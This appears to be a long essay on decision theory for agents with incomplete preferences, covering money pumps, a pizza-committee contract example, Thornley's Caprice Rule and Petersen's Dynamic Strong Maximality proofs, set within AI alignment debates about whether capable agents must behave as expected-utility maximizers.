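Both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the committee does too. John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first, so the committee has a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings.

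They will start with mushroom or anchovy, at even odds, and then get one offer. If they have mushroom, they can swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, they can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they always keep the pizza they started with. John's expected utility is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and David's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Before they find out which pizza they have, they could agree to waive both vetoes. They would then get anchovy or pepperoni at even odds, which gives John 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and David 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. The chance of anchovy is still one half, but in the other half of cases they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which they both prefer.

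This agreement has to be binding, because one of them loses 1 when the swap goes ahead and would like to back out. That person is John if they start with mushroom and David if they start with anchovy. Each accepts an even chance of losing 1 in return for an even chance of gaining 2.

Signing would be worthwhile even if each member had to give up something to do it, since each expects to gain 0.5. Gustafsson turns a similar idea into a general requirement that if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer some slightly worse version of X to Y. An agent with gaps in its preferences may therefore have a reason to give up something to bind itself, but no more than it expects to gain.

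Now suppose the chance of starting with mushroom is only one quarter. If they keep their vetoes, John's expected utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5. Waiving both would raise John's to 2.5 but lower David's to 2.25, because David would give up anchovy three times as often as he got it. Waiving only one veto doesn't benefit both members either, since the one who waives it gets nothing in return. So no contract that simply allows or forbids each swap makes both better off.

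They can solve this by randomizing. John always waives his veto, and David waives his with probability 1/3. They then swap mushroom for anchovy with probability 1/4, and anchovy for pepperoni with probability 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/4. So the chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. John's expected utility rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and David's from 2.5 to 2.75.

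With these utilities, both members would still gain if David waived his veto with any probability between one sixth and two thirds. But a probability of one third works for any utilities on which both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, because it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so it doesn't matter how much either of them likes anchovy.

### From pizza to a general claim

Wentworth and Lorell's argument concerns *strongly* incomplete preferences. An agent has these if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. The committee, for example, prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. This is the same as a preferential gap in Thornley's sense, since improving the pizza from mushroom to pepperoni still leaves the committee with no preference between that pizza and anchovy.

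An agent is only *weakly* incomplete if it sometimes lacks a preference but never in this pattern. If its strict preferences are also transitive, they fit a utility function. Suppose it has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. It can't prefer X to Z, because that would create the pattern, with Y as the third option. The options therefore fall into ranked groups, with no preferences inside a group. Numbering the groups in order gives the utilities. The agent in the 2019 post is weakly incomplete if it can only have those four pizzas. It may be indifferent between pepperoni and mushrooms and not bother to swap them. The later example is harder to dismiss because it includes anchovy.

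The general claim is that a strongly incomplete agent can gain from a contract like John and David's. Suppose it prefers C to A and has a gap between B and each of them. It might have A and be offered a swap for B, or have B and be offered a swap for C. It commits to accepting each offer with some probability, chosen so that B gains as much probability from the first swap as it loses from the second. If the two situations have probabilities *a* and *b*, and the agent accepts the respective offers with probabilities *x* and *y*, it needs *ax* = *by*. In the pizza example with one quarter mushroom, *a* is 1/4, *b* is 3/4 and *x* is 1, so *y* is 1/3.

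Overall, the contract moves probability from A to C, which is an improvement whatever the agent thinks of B. An agent that has signed it also treats B as at least as good as A, so its preferences have one fewer gap. Wentworth and Lorell expected an agent to keep making such contracts until no strong incompleteness remained, at which point a utility function would describe the agent. They concluded that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will maximize utility after all.

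The gain depends on both offers having some chance of turning up. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, *b* is zero, John gains nothing by waiving his veto, and the committee loses nothing by leaving the gap open. The argument therefore gives the agent a reason to close gaps between things it expects to trade, but no reason to close the rest.

One forum commenter imagined a case in which passing up gains of this kind seems sensible. Someone expects to have children and doesn't mind which children they will be. Once the children are born, the parent would refuse a reward for rewinding time and having different ones, even ones that seemed just as good beforehand. From the standpoint before the birth, the parent will be turning down a free reward, but few people would want to bind themselves to accept it. This doesn't refute the contract argument, because the parent's preferences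 change at the birth, whereas John's and David's stay the same throughout. But it does suggest that a disposition to keep what one has isn't always a fault to fix.

### Planning ahead instead

John and David do badly without a contract partly because they consider offers one at a time and accept only those that neither of them objects to. Sami Petersen made this criticism in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), saying that Wentworth and Lorell had implicitly assumed that the agent looks only one step ahead and keeps some default option unless it prefers the alternative. An agent with incomplete preferences needn't do either.

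The second assumption comes from the committee model. Wentworth said in the same thread that he normally takes "no preference" to mean that the agent won't trade either option for the other. Thornley instead defines a preference as reliable choice in *The shutdown problem* (2024), so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. A committee with vetoes can represent the preferences of either kind of agent, but only Wentworth's kind will act as though it had vetoes.

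Thornley's main reply to "Why Not Subagents?" used the single-sweetening money pump, in which the second swap adds a dollar instead of costing one. The owner has the egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the album. If the owner accepts, the dealer will then offer to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Wentworth's 2019 policy leaves the owner with the egg but no dollar, and Thornley's own first policy can too.

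He therefore proposed a new rule, the Caprice Rule. The agent compares every available sequence of trades on each of its utility functions. It rejects any sequence if another does better on some of these functions and equally well on the rest, then chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

Suppose the owner has two utility functions. Both give the egg 5 and a dollar 1, but one gives the album 10 and the other gives it 2. The owner can reach three outcomes:

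- Keeping the egg scores 5 on both functions.
- Swapping once, for the album, scores 10 on the first function and 2 on the second.
- Swapping twice, for the egg and a dollar, scores 6 on both.

The third outcome beats the first on both functions, so the rule requires the owner to accept the first swap. The owner can then keep the album or trade it for the egg and a dollar, since neither outcome beats the other on both functions. In the single-souring pump, the same rule prevents the owner from paying to get the egg back. It also closes the loophole that Thornley's first policy left in Gustafsson's four-offer pump.

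One commenter under Petersen's post was uneasy that the prospect of a later offer makes the owner reliably swap the egg for the album, despite having no preference between them. Petersen answered that the owner can still end up with either the album or the egg plus a dollar. That seems sufficient if the owner cares only about what they end up with. Someone who wanted the owner never to go out of their way to exchange an egg for an album would still have a reason to worry.

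### The Caprice Rule and the pizza contract

Unlike the single-sweetening pump, the pizza example involves chance, so to apply the Caprice Rule we can compare plans by their expected utilities. In the version with even odds, John and David have four simple plans. The last row of the table shows what happens if they decide each offer by tossing a fair coin.

| Plan | Chances of each final topping | John | David |
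|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom 1/2, anchovy 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept only mushroom to anchovy | Anchovy 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only anchovy to pepperoni | Mushroom 1/2, pepperoni 1/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy 1/2, pepperoni 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Toss a coin over each offer | Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 1/2, pepperoni 1/4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Accepting both swaps is better for each member than refusing both, so the Caprice Rule excludes refusing both, which is the plan the vetoes lead to. The agent can pick any of the three other simple plans. It therefore avoids the loss that the contract was meant to prevent, without deciding in advance how anchovy compares with the other toppings.

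Wentworth thought that wherever the members of a committee would make a deal, a single agent with the same incomplete preferences would commit itself to acting the same way, though he had never worked through the math. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to what it would otherwise have done. The table shows why both could think they were right. An agent that would otherwise refuse both swaps strictly prefers to commit itself to accepting them. An agent that compares whole plans before the chance events resolve would not have refused both anyway, so it does not strictly prefer making the commitment.

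But the agent has to plan its swaps before it gets a pizza. Suppose it starts thinking about them only afterwards. It has no preference between keeping mushroom and swapping it for anchovy, or between keeping anchovy and swapping it for pepperoni. An agent that chooses arbitrarily might toss a coin in either case, which gives the results in the last row. These are halfway between the results of refusing both swaps and accepting both, and worse on each utility function than accepting both. So choosing at random, as Thornley's agents do, recovers only part of the gain unless the agent also plans.

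An expected utility maximizer doesn't have this problem. If it ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, it will accept either swap when offered, without having to think about the offers beforehand, know the odds, or commit itself to anything. Its separate decisions fit together without the extra effort that an agent with gaps in its preferences needs. This is a real advantage of complete preferences, and it may be what makes the contract argument attractive.

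### Trades the agent can't foresee

Thornley presented his critics with a dilemma. If the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, it can follow the Caprice Rule and has no need to complete its preferences. If it doesn't know, it may well end up with something worse than it could have had, but, as Thornley had argued in his original post, one can blame its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

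A footnote in Petersen's post uses the single-sweetening pump to support the second half of the dilemma. An owner who doesn't know about the second offer might keep the egg and miss the dollar, but so might an owner with complete preferences who is indifferent between the egg and the album.

This doesn't apply to every owner with complete preferences. An owner who prefers the album to the egg will take the album and can later get the egg and a dollar, but one who prefers the egg will keep it and always miss the dollar. For an agent that can't foresee its trades, completing its preferences in one direction helps with some dealers and hurts with others.

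A more realistic agent knows roughly how likely various offers are, rather than knowing every trade or nothing. The pizza contract is an example, since John and David know the odds but not which pizza they will get. Thornley's counterexample to the contract argument is another. It has two equally likely money pumps, and the agent has a 0.5 chance of a dominated outcome whether or not it commits itself in advance.

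A case with the egg and the album shows how this can happen. The owner must first take one or the other. Then one of two dealers turns up, with equal probability. The first will give the egg and a dollar to anyone who took the album, and the second will give the album and a dollar to anyone who took the egg. An owner who commits to taking the egg will meet the first dealer half the time, and will then have only an egg when they could have had an egg and a dollar. An owner who commits to taking the album misses out in the same way when the second dealer turns up. Tossing a coin doesn't change the odds. Someone who had ranked the egg and the album would do no better, because they wouldn't know which dealer was coming either.

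However, the chance of a dominated outcome isn't all that matters. Suppose the owner tosses a coin to decide what to take. If they then refuse whatever the dealer offers, they end up with the egg half the time and the album half the time. If they accept whatever the dealer offers, they are equally likely to end up with the egg, the album, the egg and a dollar, or the album and a dollar. The chance of a dominated outcome is 0.5 under both plans, but the second gives them an extra dollar half the time, so it is better on both of their utility functions.

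Even here, the owner can gain by deciding in advance how to treat offers that involve a gap. Thornley is right that ranking the egg and the album wouldn't protect the owner, but Wentworth and Lorell are also right that uncertainty about offers doesn't make advance commitments useless. The owner only has to decide how to respond to these two dealers, and can still treat a later choice between an egg and an album however they like.

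### Small decision trees and large ones

Wentworth also objected that small decision trees are a misleading model of an agent's environment. A real agent faces a huge number of choices and knows about few of them in advance. An example with only two swaps and one dealer makes it look easy for an agent to keep a gap in its preferences without ending up worse off.

When a reader raised this objection, Petersen replied that his results on incomplete preferences apply to any tree that faithfully represents the agent's problem, however large or complex the tree is. He added that the agent could even be wrong about the tree and assign zero probability to events that will occur. It would then make some mistakes, but so would an agent with complete preferences in the same class of situations.

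This addresses the doubt about whether a good plan exists, but not how the agent could find one without much computation. Twenty yes-or-no offers allow more than a million possible sequences of answers, and an agent that followed the Caprice Rule literally would have to compare them all. It can avoid this by picking one of its utility functions, or a weighted average of them, and following it until the series ends. If every utility function has positive weight in the average, no available plan can beat the result on some functions and match it on the rest. This takes no more work than maximizing expected utility normally does.

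The shortcut gives Wentworth and Lorell part of what they wanted, since an agent that uses it looks like an expected utility maximizer for as long as the series lasts. An agent that uses a randomized contract can look like one too. When the chance of mushroom is one quarter, the contract in which David waives his veto a third of the time is one of the best plans under a utility function that weights John's utilities by one third and David's by two thirds. This function assigns 4/3 to mushroom and 7/3 to each of the other two toppings, so it favors always swapping mushroom for anchovy and is indifferent to how often anchovy is swapped for pepperoni. Wentworth later claimed that the Caprice Rule itself completes an agent's preferences over time.

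### Completion by a designer or a training process

Even if the agent has no reason to complete its own preferences, its developer or training process might complete them. A developer chooses how a system will behave before knowing which situations it will face, and so is in the same position as John and David before they see their pizza. A training process that adjusts a system according to its average results over many situations is in a similar position.

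Suppose a developer runs a thousand pizza-buying agents. Half start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they all refuse to swap, the developer gets 500 mushroom pizzas and 500 anchovy. If they all accept, the developer gets 500 anchovy and 500 pepperoni. No agent acts against its preferences by refusing, but a developer who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, and can't decide how either compares with anchovy, would still want agents that accept both swaps. This version of the argument is harder for Thornley to answer by pointing to the agent's own planning, because each agent may learn about its offer only when it already has a pizza.

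It does depend on what the developer wants. Here the developer cares about pizza, and the gap is an obstacle to getting a better mix of toppings. Another developer might want the gap because they don't want the system to work at exchanging one kind of outcome for another. Thornley wants gaps for this reason, and *The shutdown problem* proposes training agents to have them by giving less reward when an agent keeps choosing the same kind of outcome. This training rewards the agent for keeping its gap, and whether that outweighs the gains from closing it depends on the rewards.

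In the same work, Thornley says that preferential gaps are possible, trainable and maintainable. He supports the last claim by pointing out that agents with gaps can avoid dominated strategies. That is a good answer to the money pumps, but the contract argument needs a further one, because a developer could gain from closing a gap that has never harmed the agent. The pizza example can't show how strong this pressure is in practice, since that depends on how systems learn. If a training process rewards each agent only for getting something it prefers to what it had, nothing in the reward favors swapping mushroom for anchovy. If it instead gives every topping a score, the scores rank anchovy against the rest, and the agent learns from a complete ranking from the start.

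## What has been proved about choice rules for incomplete preferences?

Thornley and his critics illustrated their rules with small examples but gave few proofs. In August 2023, the economist Sami Petersen tried to supply the proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He defines a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) and argues that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows it avoids both forcing and non-forcing money pumps, however large the decision tree.

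The work has since moved beyond the forum, and Petersen lists the paper "Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom" as forthcoming in the journal *Theory and Decision*. Its abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, describes a conflict between two common views. One is the economist Robert Aumann's view that Completeness neither describes people accurately nor has much force as a norm. The other is that a rational person's choices should be consistent over time.

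### Two standards

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if it is immune to every forcing money pump, and *opportunistic* if it is also immune to the non-forcing pumps. An opportunistic agent therefore never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. An *invulnerable* agent is both unexploitable and opportunistic, which is equivalent to being opportunistic, since every opportunistic agent is unexploitable.

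The owner of the egg and the album is unexploitable without any special rule, because their preferences never require them to pay a dollar to get the egg back. But if they toss a coin at each node, they'll sometimes pay the dollar, so they aren't opportunistic. Yudkowsky's complaint about agents that "forego free money" was also about opportunism, so a reply to him has to meet that standard.

### Consistency without Completeness

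Petersen mostly doesn't assume that preferences are transitive. He uses a weaker condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if, for any options X₁ to Xₙ,

if X₁ ≽ X₂, X₂ ≽ X₃, …, and Xₙ₋₁ ≽ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

So the agent can't have a circle of weak preferences that includes a strict one. This excludes the pizza eater, but it allows an agent to weakly prefer X to Y and Y to Z without ranking X against Z. Suzumura showed that preferences meet the condition exactly when filling in the missing ones can produce a complete and transitive ranking.

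The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality asks for no more than this. He acknowledges that giving up Transitivity is much more controversial than giving up Completeness. His example is a teacher who knows each student's ability only as a range of scores:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
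| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats overlapping ranges as a draw. Ann beats Bob because she is clearly better at maths and they draw in English. Bob and Carol each win one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol draw in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley doesn't think the teacher has to.

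But I doubt that Bob and Carol are equal. Suppose a fourth student, Dan, has Bob's range in maths and 76–85 in English. Dan beats Bob, but he and Carol each win one subject, so the teacher's method makes Dan and Carol equal too. Then Bob is equal to Carol, Carol is equal to Dan, and Dan is better than Bob, which violates even Suzumura consistency. The teacher would do better to have a gap between Bob and Carol. Petersen's results don't depend on this example, since all transitive preferences are Suzumura consistent and the owner of the egg has transitive preferences.

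### Strong maximality

A choice rule takes a set of options and returns the ones the agent may choose. The usual rule for complete preferences, *optimality*, permits an option only if the agent weakly prefers it to every other. If the owner is offered the egg or the album, optimality permits neither. *Maximality* permits an option unless the agent strictly prefers another option in the set to it, so the owner may choose either.

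Bradley thinks maximality is slightly too lenient. Suppose the teacher has one prize to give and all three students are eligible. Maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol. But Bob is out, because Ann is better, and the teacher considers Carol exactly as good as Bob. Bradley holds that if an agent is indifferent between two available options, it should be permitted to choose both or neither. His own rule, *strong maximality*, therefore permits only Ann:

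X is strongly maximal in a set if and only if the set contains no Y and Z such that Y ≻ Z and a chain of indifferences links X to Z.

An agent can apply the rule by elimination. It first removes every option that it likes less than some other option in the set. It then removes any option that it considers exactly as good as one it has already removed, and repeats this second step until no more options can be removed.

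Strong maximality needs Suzumura consistency, because otherwise it can eliminate every option. Suppose X₁ ≽ X₂ ≽ X₃ but X₃ ≻ X₁. The rule removes X₁ because X₃ is preferred to it. X₂ is either worse than X₁ or exactly as good, so the rule removes it too, and then removes X₃ for the same reason. Bradley proves that when the number of options is finite, the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. He also proves that with transitive preferences it permits exactly the same options as maximality. So for the owner of the egg, strong maximality means not choosing anything they like less than another available option.

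### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Applied one node at a time, this doesn't protect the owner from the single-souring pump. When they have the album and can pay a dollar to get the egg back, they like neither option less than the other. Petersen therefore adds a condition about the past. Let S(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal at node n, where a plan specifies what the agent will do at every later point, and let node 0 be the start of the tree. When the agent knows what each choice leads to, DSM permits a plan p at node n if and only if

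- (a) p is in S(n), and
- (b) there is no other plan q in S(n) such that q was in S(0) and p was not.

The agent first narrows down the plans using its present preferences, then uses the past only to break ties among those that remain, so it never has to act against a present preference. One of Thornley's commenters had suggested the same order of steps as a fix for his policy.

Petersen's summary says that the chosen plan must not have been "previously strictly dominated" by another plan that is acceptable now. This must refer to how each plan stood at the start, when the egg was still available for free. A direct comparison would allow the losing swap, because the owner never preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar.

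In the single-souring pump, the rule works like this:

1. At the start, the owner can end up with the egg, the album, or the egg minus a dollar. They prefer the egg to the egg minus a dollar, so S(0) contains only the plans that lead to the egg or the album. They may keep the egg, or swap it and plan to keep the album.
2. If they swap, they can then keep the album or pay for the egg. They have no preference between these, so both pass condition (a). But the album was acceptable at the start and the egg minus a dollar wasn't, so condition (b) rules out paying. The owner keeps the album.

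In the single-sweetening pump, the owner can get the egg, the album, or the egg plus a dollar:

1. They prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so S(0) contains only the plans that lead to the album or to the egg plus a dollar. Both begin by swapping the egg for the album, so the owner has to swap.
2. They can then keep the album or take the egg and the dollar. Both options were acceptable at the start, so DSM permits either.

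DSM also protects against Gustafsson's four-offer pump. At the start, only the egg and the album are acceptable, because every other outcome is one of them minus some money. The owner therefore refuses to pay at the first offer, which Thornley's original policy didn't guarantee.

The rule still selects a sensible option after the agent has made a mistake. Suppose the owner has reached a node where they can only have the egg minus one dollar or the egg minus two. Neither was acceptable at the start, so condition (b) excludes nothing, and condition (a) selects the egg minus one dollar. Thornley's original policy would have forbidden both options.

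### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A rule for comparing plans doesn't determine how an agent treats its own future choices. This matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, a series of choices can serve someone badly even when each one seems to serve them well. Suppose someone would like to go to a party, have one drink and leave. They would rather stay home than get drunk, but after one drink they'll want several more.

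A *naive* agent picks the plan it likes best, takes the first step, and then reconsiders its plans. It goes to the party meaning to have one drink, and gets drunk. A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction to predict what it will want later and considers only plans it will actually follow, so it stays at home. A *resolute* agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else, so it has one drink and leaves. People in AI alignment often discuss an informal version of resoluteness called "updatelessness".

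Decision theorists disagree about which of these is right, so Petersen considers all three. Most of the work consists of six propositions about naive agents, sophisticated agents, and a short-sighted agent that doesn't plan.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | What it faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong maximality, one step at a time | Known outcomes | It is unexploitable |
| 2 | Naively, with DSM | Known outcomes | Acceptable plans stay acceptable, so it is opportunistic |
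| 3 | Naively, with DSM | Chance events whose probabilities don't depend on later plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |
| 4 | Sophisticatedly, with strong maximality | Some trees | It can fail to be opportunistic |
| 5 | Sophisticatedly, with DSM | Known outcomes | It reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticatedly, with DSM | Chance events, including those that depend on later plans | Acceptable plans stay acceptable |

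Petersen offers no separate derivation for resolute agents. By definition, they never carry out a plan that looked worse than another from the start.

### When the agent knows the outcomes

The proof of Proposition 1 is simple. In a forcing money pump, the agent repeatedly trades one option for another that it strictly prefers, and ends with something it likes less than what it started with. Those preferences form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency forbids. The proof doesn't require the agent to foresee later offers. Gustafsson calls his four-offer pump forcing, which is consistent with Proposition 1 because the agent is compelled to pay by his precaution rule and not by its preferences alone.

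Proposition 2 concerns the harder, non-forcing pumps. It states that a naive agent following DSM will continue to consider a plan acceptable while the plan remains available, and will never come to accept a plan it previously ruled out. The proof is simplest for an agent that has followed the rule up to some node n.

1. Take any plan that was acceptable at the start and is still available at n. At the start, no available option eliminated it. The agent has fewer options at n than it did then, so nothing can eliminate it now, and it is in S(n). It was also in S(0), so it passes condition (b).
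2. The agent reached n by following a plan that was acceptable at the start. By step 1, that plan is still acceptable.
3. Now take any plan that is available at n but wasn't acceptable at the start. Even if it is in S(n), so is the plan from step 2, which was in S(0). Condition (b) therefore rules out the new plan.

So the acceptable plans at n are exactly those that were acceptable at the start and are still available. This holds at every node, so the agent ends up with an outcome that was strongly maximal in the whole tree. It can't have passed up anything it prefers to that outcome.

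Petersen calls this result unsurprising, but it settles the question that the single-souring pump raised. The owner's second swap was tempting only because comparing the two remaining options left out the egg, and the proof shows that remembering the original comparison is enough in any finite tree. The drawback is that what the agent accepts at node 2 depends on an option it can no longer have, so DSM violates Gustafsson's principle of Decision-Tree Separability, just as Thornley's policy does. The theorem therefore won't persuade someone who is convinced that rationality requires Separability.

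### When chance is involved

To deal with uncertainty, Petersen needs to value gambles without a single utility function, so he uses a 2017 theorem by Bradley that extends Jeffrey's theory of desirability to incomplete preferences. The theorem represents the agent by a set of desirability measures, each of which fills in the agent's missing preferences in one coherent way. The owner's preferences over the egg, the egg plus a dollar and the album can be completed in five ways. The album can rank above both eggs, level with the egg plus a dollar, between the two, level with the egg alone, or below both.

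The agent weakly prefers one plan to another if every measure rates it at least as highly. It strictly prefers the plan if, in addition, some measure rates it higher, which is also the comparison that Thornley's Caprice Rule makes. Each measure V values a plan p that depends on chance by a weighted average,

V(p) = Σ P(s, given p) × V(pₛ),

where s is a possible result of the chance event and pₛ is what the plan tells the agent to do after it.

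Proposition 3 adds two assumptions to this way of valuing plans. First, the agent's preferences are stable, meaning that its ranking of the same continuations doesn't change as it moves through the tree. Second, the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward. A coin toss meets the second condition because the coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent plans to do next.

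Together, the two assumptions keep the owner's judgments before the coin toss consistent with their judgments after it. Suppose the owner plans to take the album if the coin lands tails and the egg minus a dollar if it lands heads, although on heads they could have the egg without losing the dollar. Switching to the egg without the loss makes the heads branch better on every measure. It doesn't change the chance of heads, so it also makes the whole plan better on every measure. An acceptable plan therefore can't contain an instruction like this, so once the owner sees the coin, they won't reject what they planned.

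The agent still shouldn't switch freely between acceptable plans. In the version of John and David's pizza example with even odds, accepting both swaps was better for both of them than refusing both, and accepting only one swap, either one, was also acceptable. They can therefore keep mushroom if they plan to swap anchovy, or keep anchovy if they plan to swap mushroom. But an agent that switches between these two plans could end up refusing whichever swap it was offered, which is the one plan it had ruled out. It can avoid this by sticking with the plan it picked at the start, and by Proposition 3 it will never have a reason to drop that plan.

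### Where backward induction goes wrong

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the chance of reaching town depends on what the hitchhiker plans to do there. Replacing "pay" with "don't pay" improves the branch in which they get to town but makes that branch less likely. The argument for Proposition 3 fails in this case, and Petersen next considers sophisticated agents.

A sophisticated agent plans its choices by working backward from the end of the tree. It gets stuck when it has no preference between two later options, because it can't predict which one it will take. Rabinowicz suggested splitting the tree at each such point into two versions, one for each option, then solving every version and comparing the solutions. This works for the owner in both pumps. In the single-sweetening pump, for example, the versions lead to the egg, the album, and the egg plus a dollar, and the owner rules out the plain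 egg by comparing them.

Proposition 4 states that splitting isn't always enough if the agent relies on strong maximality alone. Petersen traces the problem to the failure of Set Expansion, the property that if two options are both acceptable in a small set, and one remains acceptable when more options are added, the other does too. For example, suppose the teacher must either give the prize to Carol now or go on to choose between Ann and Bob. Working backward, the teacher first eliminates Bob, because Ann beats him. That leaves Ann and Carol, who are unranked, so either may have the prize. But if the teacher compares all three at once, Carol is ruled out because she is level with Bob. Working backward doesn't rule her out, because Bob is eliminated before she is compared with him.

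DSM fixes this through condition (b). When the teacher compared every plan at the start, giving the prize to Ann was acceptable and giving it to Carol wasn't, so DSM breaks the tie in Ann's favor. Proposition 5 generalizes this by showing that backward induction with splitting and DSM reaches a strongly maximal outcome in every tree without chance events. The example requires intransitive preferences, since the teacher doesn't prefer Ann to Carol, so the repair matters less if one thinks preferences must be transitive.

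Proposition 6 is the most general of the six. With stable preferences and the same method of valuing plans, DSM with backward induction keeps acceptable plans acceptable even when probabilities depend on what the agent will do later. Petersen's example is Sequential Transparent Newcomb, a puzzle by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus. Like the hitchhiker's case, it involves predictions of the agent's choices.

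The result covers only plans that the agent expects itself to carry out. A sophisticated hitchhiker who will prefer not to pay once in town knows this in advance, so he can't plan to pay and stays in the desert. This is a real loss, but sophisticated hitchhikers with complete preferences suffer it too, and resolute hitchhikers get the ride whether or not their preferences are complete.

### What the propositions assume

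These results all assume a finite decision tree that the agent knows, or at least has probabilities for. Petersen separately considers an agent that hasn't thought of some of its options, mainly to find out whether its preference gaps survive. The assumption of stable preferences excludes some ordinary cases, such as a parent whose preferences about which children to have change when the children are born. It would also exclude an AI that its developers retrain halfway through a plan.

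The agent's beliefs have to be precise as well. Bradley's theorem allows for an agent that is unsure of the probabilities, and represents the agent by a set of pairs, each made up of one assignment of probabilities and one of desirabilities. Petersen simplifies this by using a single assignment of probabilities. The derivations therefore don't cover an agent that can't say whether a war or a drought is more likely, although such uncertainty is a common reason for incomplete preferences. *Bracketing Cluelessness* addresses this harder case with a different choice rule, and argues that a natural extension of the rule to sequences of choices also keeps an agent from giving up value without getting anything in return.

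The propositions set no limit on how much the agent can compute. Finding S(0) directly means comparing every plan in the tree, so a real agent would need the same shortcut as with the Caprice Rule, which is to follow one completion of its preferences until the tree ends. Petersen and Wentworth disagree about whether the agent still has incomplete preferences in any useful sense while it does this.

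The post shows that DSM is enough to avoid losses, but not that an agent needs a rule that strict. The journal paper seems to go further. Its abstract describes "the most permissive preference-based choice rule" of its kind for an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. From such a result, a designer could learn how much freedom an agent can keep, which matters if that freedom is the reason for leaving gaps in its preferences. Assuming transitivity again is a small restriction, since few people in the dispute wanted to defend preferences like the teacher's.

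Writers who weren't thinking about AI have also disputed, with different arguments, the claim that avoiding losses requires complete preferences. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari can still choose rationally over time. The economist Michael Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, holds that however one defines preferences, an agent can violate Completeness or Transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off.

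Petersen calls avoiding foreseeable losses only a "seemingly relevant" condition for being capable, and an agent could meet it while being bad at nearly everything. The propositions also apply only to agents that follow the rule, which excludes, for example, an owner who tosses a coin at each node. So to predict whether an AI with preferential gaps will waste what it values, we need to know how it plans as well as what it prefers.

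## Does avoiding losses make an agent act as if its preferences were complete?

An agent that follows DSM, Petersen's rule for choosing among plans, gives up some freedom to avoid losses. Once the owner has swapped the egg for the album, they will always refuse to pay a dollar to swap back. Someone who valued the egg and the album equally would refuse too. Several critics suspected that such an agent ends up with preferences that are effectively complete. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls this process *trammelling*. If it goes far enough, an agent with preferential gaps would behave like an expected utility maximizer, even if Thornley is right that such agents can avoid dominated strategies.

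### The agent as a black box

Charlie Steiner raised the objection in the comments on Thornley's post. An agent that follows Thornley's policy has incomplete preferences and remembers what it has turned down. But Steiner argued that to an observer, it looks like an agent that assigns equal value to whichever things it happened to choose between first. If people can't control the order in which the agent meets its options, or if it has already met most of them, they will see only complete preferences. Another commenter compared this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to think better of an option after choosing it, which may make them more consistent over time.

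Lucius Bushnaq went further, arguing that decision theorists treat an agent as a black box that takes in information and puts out decisions, and that their theorems concern only whether some utility function describes those decisions. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the agent has a stored list of all its preferences or decides as it goes along. Bushnaq concluded that the agent in Thornley's counterexample has complete preferences and that the complete class theorem therefore applies to it.

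Economists have long argued about a similar idea. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), people have often defended Completeness on the grounds that "people, in the end, make choices." Savage saw how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is automatically complete, because an agent can't prefer each of two things to the other. But the owner's preferences show that it isn't always transitive. The owner doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, or the album to the egg, but does prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg. So a utility function still can't represent the relation.

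### What the preferences are about

Thornley answered Bushnaq with the example of an agent that, like the pizza eater, pays to trade in a circle, from vanilla ice cream to strawberry to chocolate and back to vanilla. If its preferences are about flavors, we can expect a capable agent to stop. If its preferences are about whole sequences of trades, it may have gotten the sequence it wanted most. The coherence argument is supposed to predict that such an agent will change its behavior, so anyone who uses the argument has to say what the agent's preferences are about.

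Thornley argued that once we specify what an agent's preferences are about, an observer can find violations of Completeness from the agent's choices alone. Suppose the preferences are about what the agent ends up with. The observer could make many copies of the agent and offer each copy one choice. Suppose the copies always take the egg plus a dollar over the egg, but some take the album and some don't when the alternative is either version of the egg. Then no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars fits their choices. The observer uses copies because an agent that has already turned something down may choose differently the next time.

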